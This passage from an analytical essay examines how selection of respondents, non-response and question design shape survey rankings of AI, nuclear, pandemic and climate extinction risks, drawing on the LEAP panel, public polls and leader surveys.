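The institute recruited some of the specialists at major workshops on AI and biosecurity. People attend such workshops because they think AI matters for biological risk, so recruiting there could have raised the estimates that assumed more capable AI, though it is less likely to have raised the 0.3% baseline estimate. Other respondents were faculty at leading molecular biology laboratories, who were not recruited through an interest in AI.

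Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on the test only after 2030. The institute and a partner organisation found that a model available in April 2025 had already done so. By the specialists' own reasoning, the estimate for 2028 should have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

A later survey by the same institute doesn't support that. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was again 0.3%, although this event is slightly broader and AI had improved. It fell to 0.2% after participants learned that AI had helped novices less than expected in a laboratory trial. The samples were different, and some people may not have known about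 the earlier test result. Still, what people say would change their forecasts seems to be a poor guide to what a later group will forecast.

The middle half of the answers in that survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. So even when the question specifies one year and a fixed number of deaths, and the subject has a long record of outbreaks, the choice of respondents could still move the median a lot.

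An annual probability also looks misleadingly small beside one for several decades. If the chance of an event is *f* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. The epidemic's 0.3% a year therefore comes to 5.8% over 20 years, slightly above the nuclear specialists' 5% for a similar period. But the death threshold for the epidemic is only a hundredth of the one for the nuclear war, and an eight-thousandth of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

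The tournament is again almost the only source on the largest disasters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* reports that both experts and superforecasters thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

### Why extinction numbers are so rare

Specialists may keep quiet about extinction because they are cautious, because their work has other purposes, or because they think the number is close to zero. These reasons would distort a comparison with AI in different ways. Suppose a table gives AI 3% and nuclear war 0.5%, and the nuclear figure is the median of 20 specialists who were willing to answer, out of 100. What the other 80 believe could change everything:

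| Why 80 specialists gave no number | What they would say if pressed | Median of all 100 | AI compared with nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are afraid of sounding alarmist | 5% | 5% | Nuclear war ranks first |
| They work on other questions | Answers spread evenly around 0.5% | About 0.5% | 6 to 1 |
| They think the idea is absurd | 0.001% | 0.001% | 3,000 to 1 |

There is good evidence that climate scientists are cautious. Kemp and colleagues describe a culture in climate science that tends to "err on the side of least drama", and think the IPCC's need for consensus can reinforce it. If the most worried scientists censor themselves most, the published record understates climate risk, and rankings exaggerate AI's lead over it. But scientists who refuse to put a number on something unmeasurable might do so whether they suspect the risk is 0.01% or 10%. In that case, their silence would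 make the sample smaller without biasing it.

Nuclear specialists also tend to describe probabilities in words. American, Russian and European security experts answered a questionnaire in 2015 for NTI's *Rising Nuclear Dangers*. Nearly all thought the use of nuclear weapons had become more likely, though the probability remained low. Readers can interpret a word like "low" in many ways. Williams and colleagues cite a survey in which people read "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%.

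But caution can't be the whole explanation for nuclear specialists. When asked and paid, 110 of them gave probabilities and wrote a median of about 3,800 words each explaining their answers. Lugar got 85 busy people to answer without any mention of payment. It seems likelier that hardly anyone had asked them about extinction, because the organisers had other purposes. Lugar wanted support for securing loose weapons, and for that purpose the event that matters is one bomb in one city. Climate research concentrated on 1.5°C and 2°C partly because those are the Paris Agreement's targets.

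Missing estimates of this kind don't bias a ranking in any particular direction, but what people use to fill the gap can. If someone compiling a list of extinction risks enters the 5% for 10 million deaths without converting it to a probability of extinction, nuclear war will look far worse than it should. If they use their own guess instead, they introduce a selection effect, because most of these guesses have come from people who study existential risk.

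Some specialists surely think the number is close to zero. Two of those in the 2024 survey gave even 10 million deaths a probability of zero. If people with this view stay out of surveys on extinction, the existing nuclear estimates come from the more worried part of the field, so they are too high and AI's lead is understated. The tournament's 0.55% could be inflated this way because its dozen or so nuclear specialists had signed up for a summer of forecasting existential risk. AI researchers who find the idea silly also stay away, which inflates the AI figure, and the two effects cancel only if they are equally strong.

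Biology also raises fears of information hazards, which kept engineered pathogens out of the tournament's main debate. A probability alone reveals little, but if forecasters can't explain their reasoning in public, others can't correct it. No one knows whether this makes the estimates too high or too low.

A survey could distinguish these reasons fairly cheaply by offering separate boxes for "zero", "I have no view" and "I have a view but prefer not to say", where the 2008 conference form had only a blank. It could also promise anonymity to a random half of the respondents. If that half gave higher numbers, fear of sounding alarmist would be part of the explanation.

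### Every field rates every risk

Williams and colleagues questioned 110 nuclear specialists, who spent a median of about seven and a half hours taking part. They asked about Taiwan, Iran, missile submarines and the use of AI in nuclear command systems, but didn't ask how likely AI, a pandemic or climate change was to cause a catastrophe. Grace's team surveyed thousands of AI researchers and didn't ask about nuclear war. The literature lacks a study that asks specialists in every field the same questions about every risk.

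A simple model shows what it could reveal. Write a group's typical answer for a risk, in log-odds, as

answer = *R*(risk) + *G*(group) + *S*(group), with *S* counted only for the group's own subject

Here *R* is how dangerous the risk looks to people in general, *G* is the group's general concern, and *S* is the amount specialists add for their own subject. When one group rates both AI and nuclear war, *G* drops out of the difference. If the group specialises in neither, *S* drops out too, leaving *R*(AI) − *R*(nuclear).

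Some invented medians for extinction by 2100 make this concrete:

| Respondents | AI | Nuclear war | AI divided by nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 6% | 0.3% | 20 |
| Nuclear specialists | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Climate specialists | 0.4% | 0.1% | 4 |
| Pandemic specialists | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 |

Pandemic specialists are twice as worried as climate specialists about both AI and nuclear war, but the two groups agree that AI is four times as dangerous. AI specialists' estimates for their own subject are higher by a factor of five, and nuclear specialists' by a factor of four. A conventional table takes each number from the specialists in that risk, so it would show 6% for AI and 0.6% for nuclear war, a ratio of ten.

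The 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues included a small version of this test. They let specialists choose a region and asked everyone how likely each region was to be the main cause if a nuclear catastrophe happened. Specialists who chose the Korean Peninsula gave it 28%, and the others gave it 20%. The figures were 25% and 20% for Russia and NATO, 15% and 10% for China and the United States, and 15% in both groups for India and Pakistan. Only the Korean difference was statistically significant. This preference for one's own subject is mild, far below a factor of five, but the respondents all belonged to one profession and had to make their percentages add up to 100. The difference between AI researchers and arms control experts could be much larger.

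The model doesn't explain why specialists rate the risk from their own subject higher. They may know more about it, or they may have entered the field because it already worried them. Outsiders may be poorly informed, since a climate scientist's view of AI, for example, may come from the news. It would help to ask people how much they had read about each risk, and to include a group that doesn't specialize in any of them, such as historians or civil engineers.

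The samples should come from defined lists: authors at the main AI conferences, contributors to IPCC reports, members of nuclear policy networks, and authors in virology and public health journals. Roughly a hundred people per field looks feasible, judging by the 2024 survey. Everyone should get the same invitation, which shouldn't name AI or any other single risk, and the payment should vary at random, as in the Norwegian survey.

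Each person would then estimate the probability of several sizes of disaster for each risk, such as 10 million deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity, and extinction, all by the same date. These estimates would replace guesswork about how to convert one threshold to another. The answer sheet would need to allow probabilities as small as one in a million, and the organisers would have to say in advance how to classify disasters with mixed causes. Kemp and colleagues worry that climate change could help start a war, and a nuclear war that follows a climate-driven famine could count as a nuclear disaster, a climate disaster or both.

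If nuclear, climate and pandemic specialists all ranked AI as the top extinction risk, it would be very hard to argue that AI leads the published rankings because people who worry about AI choose to work on it. If only AI specialists ranked it first, its lead would be due to who was surveyed, unless the AI specialists could show that they knew something the others had missed.

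## Do wider panels and the public put AI first?

No survey has yet asked specialists in every field the same questions about every risk. But since 2025 a panel of several hundred AI experts has made monthly forecasts, and other organisations have asked the public and international leaders to compare dangers. Most of these people have no link to existential risk research, so their answers are a partial check on AI's top ranking in the older tables.

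### Recruiting the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, and drew up lists in four fields. The computer scientists were highly cited AI researchers and researchers who had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. The industry experts had contributed to leading AI models or worked for well-funded AI companies. The economists included highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of American economists, and people who had attended economics conferences on AI. The policy experts were research staff at institutions such as Brookings, RAND and the Future of Life Institute. Invitees could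 also recommend colleagues with suitable credentials.

In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

The 2022 tournament found some of its experts through a forum post asking for people who had studied existential risk. LEAP's organisers started from citation counts, conference papers and staff lists, so researchers could be invited even if they had no interest in existential risk. But only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the organisers' expanded lists took part, and policy researchers were about three times as likely to join as people in industry.

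The organisers also checked for ties to effective altruism, which 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents had. These shares imply that people with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as people without them. The definition was deliberately broad, covering anyone who worked on AI safety or existential risk, anyone whose employer had received money from the movement, and anyone who described themselves as affiliated. Some of the gap may come from invitees recommending like-minded colleagues, and some may arise because it is easier to find out how respondents describe themselves than how people who never replied do.

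This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the response ratio for worry about AI. If worried people were 2.4 times as likely as unworried people to respond to Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, the true median would be somewhere between 1% and 5%. But ties to effective altruism are only a rough sign of worry, and the two surveys required different amounts of time. Grace's was a one-time survey that took a median of 16 minutes, while LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each monthly survey, and the institute pays them up to $2,000 a year for this.

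Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had originally planned to invite, which reduced the affiliated experts' weight to 12%. They also reweighted for several other traits, including employment at a top AI lab, because lab staff were 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The results hardly changed, which is reassuring, but reweighting of this size can't move a median very far. Even if every affiliated expert had given a higher answer than every unaffiliated one, cutting the affiliated experts' share from 28% to 14% would only shift the median to the 42nd percentile of the original answers.

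The check also covered the first three surveys, on AI's progress, its use in science and its adoption. People with ties to effective altruism may differ more from their colleagues about catastrophe than about how many office workers will use chatbots. And if the unaffiliated experts who joined were more worried than those who stayed away, these weights would not correct for the difference.

### A catastrophe from AI or from any cause

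LEAP's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used much the same threshold for a catastrophe as the 2022 tournament: the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists estimated the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause, and the chance that AI would directly cause one. They also gave answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

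The experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI come from two of the institute's posts, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

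The experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 10% with no scenario specified and 15% assuming rapid AI progress. The institute also divided each expert's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. The median share was 67% assuming rapid AI progress and about 30% assuming slow progress.

If AI has a 67% share of the total, it ranks first, because all the other causes share the remaining third. With a 30% share, its rank depends on how the rest is divided. Nuclear war would come first if it had 45%, but AI would if no other cause had more than 25%. The 2022 superforecasters' estimates were similar to the first case. AI made up about 27% of their combined estimates for AI, nuclear and biological catastrophe by 2100, and nuclear weapons ranked first with about half.

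Without a scenario, the experts' median for AI is half their median for all causes. AI would lose first place only if the experts put nearly all of the other half on a single danger. They more likely spread it over nuclear war, pandemics and other causes, which would leave AI ahead.

Subtracting the AI median from the total leaves about 5% for all other causes, both with rapid progress and with no scenario. The remainder is also close to 5% in the slow scenario, if 2% is 30% of the total. These figures are rough because medians don't subtract exactly, but they suggest that the experts hold the other dangers roughly constant while AI's risk rises fivefold from the slow scenario to the rapid one. If they split that 5% between nuclear and biological risks as the 2022 superforecasters did, nuclear war would get about 3.4%, which is more than AI's 2% in the slow scenario and less than its 5% with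 no scenario. AI's rank would therefore depend on how fast someone expects AI to improve.

The research group METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need for them. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that the record would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. Progress at that speed makes the slow scenario, the only one in which AI could easily lose first place, look less plausible than it did when the panel began.

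The 5% for AI by 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI specialists gave for a similar catastrophe in 2022, even though AI had improved considerably since then. Recruiting outside existential risk circles seems to have lowered the estimate, as the selection argument predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the newer panel includes economists and policy researchers, and the older group had debated for months before giving final answers. In LEAP's first three surveys, though, answers seldom differed much between the four fields.

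The tournament's forecasters think an AI catastrophe is much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. If LEAP's experts agree, they would put AI further ahead as a cause of extinction than as a cause of a catastrophe of this size.

Two features of the questions could have inflated AI's share. First, panellists gave a separate estimate for AI but not for nuclear war or pandemics. Given the unpacking bias described earlier, AI's share might have been smaller if the form had also named those risks. Second, panellists had to decide which catastrophes to count under AI. In their written reasons, experts who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a lower share treated the other dangers as substantial risks in their own right. The two groups could agree on the chance that an AI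 error starts a nuclear war and still rank the causes differently, because the first might count it under AI and the second under nuclear weapons.

### Why topic still matters

Everyone in LEAP's expert group works on AI, its economics or AI policy. The organisers chose nobody for knowledge of nuclear strategy or epidemics, so the panel has the same limitation as arms control experts asked what share of catastrophic risk is nuclear.

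Selecting people by topic probably selects for the belief that AI matters, but not necessarily for worry about it. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would prove at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while the public gave 22%. In spring 2026, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. A person who expects AI to transform the world can be hopeful overall and still think that, if something kills a tenth of humanity, AI is the most likely cause.

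The superforecasters on the panel help show how much this matters, because they were chosen for their forecasting records. Sixty of the 67 the institute invited took part, so non-response can have had little effect on their median. In 2025 they expected slightly less AI progress than the experts did. By spring 2026, their median year for AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

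Superforecasters were also at least as worried as experts about a smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters are generalists who had not built careers on AI, so their higher figure counts against topic selection as the main source of the experts' concern about AI, at least for disasters of this size. But in 2022 the groups were close on some questions about near-term AI progress and far apart on extinction, so similar forecasts for a smaller disaster do not guarantee similar forecasts for one that kills a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters had also spent most of a year answering monthly questions about AI, which may have changed how important they think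 it is.

In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts from four leading AI models, using the median as the headline figure. The median forecasts for 2100 are a 12.3% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and a 19% chance of one from any cause. With no scenario specified, AI's share of the risk is therefore about 65% by 2100, but only 43% by 2030.

AI models don't choose careers, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that one had reached superforecasters' accuracy on its benchmark in July 2026. But models learn from human writing, which very probably includes Ord's table, the tournament's results and years of forum discussion about both. Their agreement with the human panel is weak evidence for the ranking, because the same sources could have shaped both sets of answers. The estimates also depend on which model is asked. Anthropic's Opus 5 put the probability of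 a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 1.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put it at 7.5%.

### Asking the public what could cause extinction

Most members of the public have not chosen a career because of any of these risks, and polls regularly find that they put AI well down the list. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked British adults to pick up to three items from a list of possible causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first at 55%, followed by climate change at 38%, pandemics at 29% and an asteroid or meteor at 20%. AI and the loss of the world's bees each had 17%.

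AI does worse still when people have to think of the dangers themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked Americans and Dutch people for the three likeliest causes of extinction by 2100 without offering a list, and about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to effective altruism, put a similar question to 1,452 British adults in summer 2024 and weighted the answers to represent the population:

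| Possible cause of extinction | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 | Named without a list, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because most people in the second survey listed three causes, while YouGov respondents seem to have picked about two each, judging by the percentages. The extra answers should have raised AI's figure, which makes its fall more striking. AI received about 8.5% of all picks in the YouGov poll and about 3% of answers in the second survey, so seeing AI on a list may nearly triple its share. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

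Which risk ranks first in the 2024 survey depends on how the researchers group the answers. Climate change is the largest single category, but all mentions of war and weapons of mass destruction together reach 75%, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems combined. AI stays near the bottom either way.

Respondents could give only three answers, so naming one danger could mean leaving out another. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised it. They were also much less likely than others to mention climate change, which may simply have left them with an answer to use on AI.

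These percentages are not probabilities. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 17 give AI a 50% chance of causing extinction, 55 give nuclear war a 5% chance, and all other estimates are zero. A poll that counts mentions would put nuclear war far ahead. A survey that averages the probabilities would put AI first, at 8.5% against under 3% for nuclear war.

Americans rarely name AI, but they give it high odds when asked how likely it is to cause extinction. In an earlier American survey by the same think tank, the median estimate for human extinction from AI before 2100 was around 15%, although the most common single answer was about 1%. That median is three times the figure AI researchers gave in Grace's survey for extinction or a similar outcome. The public respondents polled alongside the 2022 tournament gave AI and nuclear weapons the same median chance of causing extinction, 2%. The public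 therefore ranks AI far behind nuclear war or level with it, depending on the question.

The figure for cosmic events is a reason to doubt that people name risks in proportion to their danger. Britons named cosmic events nearly three times as often as AI, yet Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at one in a million, and astronomers have found no large one on course to hit the Earth this century. People may be naming the risks they have heard most about. Most know how the dinosaurs died, many have seen a film about an asteroid, and nuclear war and climate change have had decades of news coverage. The low count for AI shows that few people in 2023 and 2024 thought of it as a way for humanity to end. That count would probably rise after a few months of alarming headlines, even if the danger stayed the same.

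The polls show that the public does not widely share the specialists' view that AI is the top risk. They can't show that the specialists are wrong, because an unselected sample removes the bias of people who chose the field but adds a bias toward risks the news has covered.

### Surveys of leaders and expert scans

Surveys of business, government and academic leaders draw on better-informed people, but they usually ask about harm in general. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts worldwide, who estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk over two years and over ten. On the ten-year list, extreme weather came first, followed by biodiversity loss, critical change to Earth systems, and misinformation. Harmful outcomes of AI came fifth.

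The scale measures severity, not the probability of extinction or any other probability, so a respondent who expects AI to put millions of people out of work could rate it as severe without believing that it could kill anyone. The ranking also depends on how the survey divides risks into rows. Environmental problems fill five of the top ten places because pollution and resource shortages have their own rows. Nuclear weapons share a single row with biological and chemical weapons, and that row is not in the ten-year top ten. So a survey far removed from effective altruism also places AI above nuclear weapons, but for a different outcome and over a much shorter period than the existential risk tables.

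For its 2026 Global Risk Report, the United Nations asked 1,300 people in 155 countries about the importance of 28 risks. Failure to act on climate change came first. Concern about AI and other new technologies rose sharply, while biological risks and new pandemics dropped the most. The UN links that drop to a shift of attention six years after Covid-19. A new pandemic is still possible, so the news seems to influence well-informed respondents too.

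Groups of scientists who focus on catastrophe tend to place AI higher. The Lancet, a medical journal, published a report on threats to human health in October 2026. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) describes two of the threats as having "extinction potential". Kommersant's *The Lancet* (2026), a Russian newspaper account, lists AI and nuclear conflict as the main threats, alongside 15 risks to the health of billions of people. AI and nuclear conflict share the top place in that account, which fits the nuclear-first and AI-first rankings equally well.

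A month later, Cremades (2026) summarised a study in the journal One Earth that ranked 15 contributors to global catastrophe by expert score. The use of AI in nuclear weapons systems ranked first. Five of the 15 centred on AI and six on climate change. But he and his colleagues looked only for emerging or neglected contributors, which favours a new technology over a danger such as nuclear war, which governments have studied since 1945.
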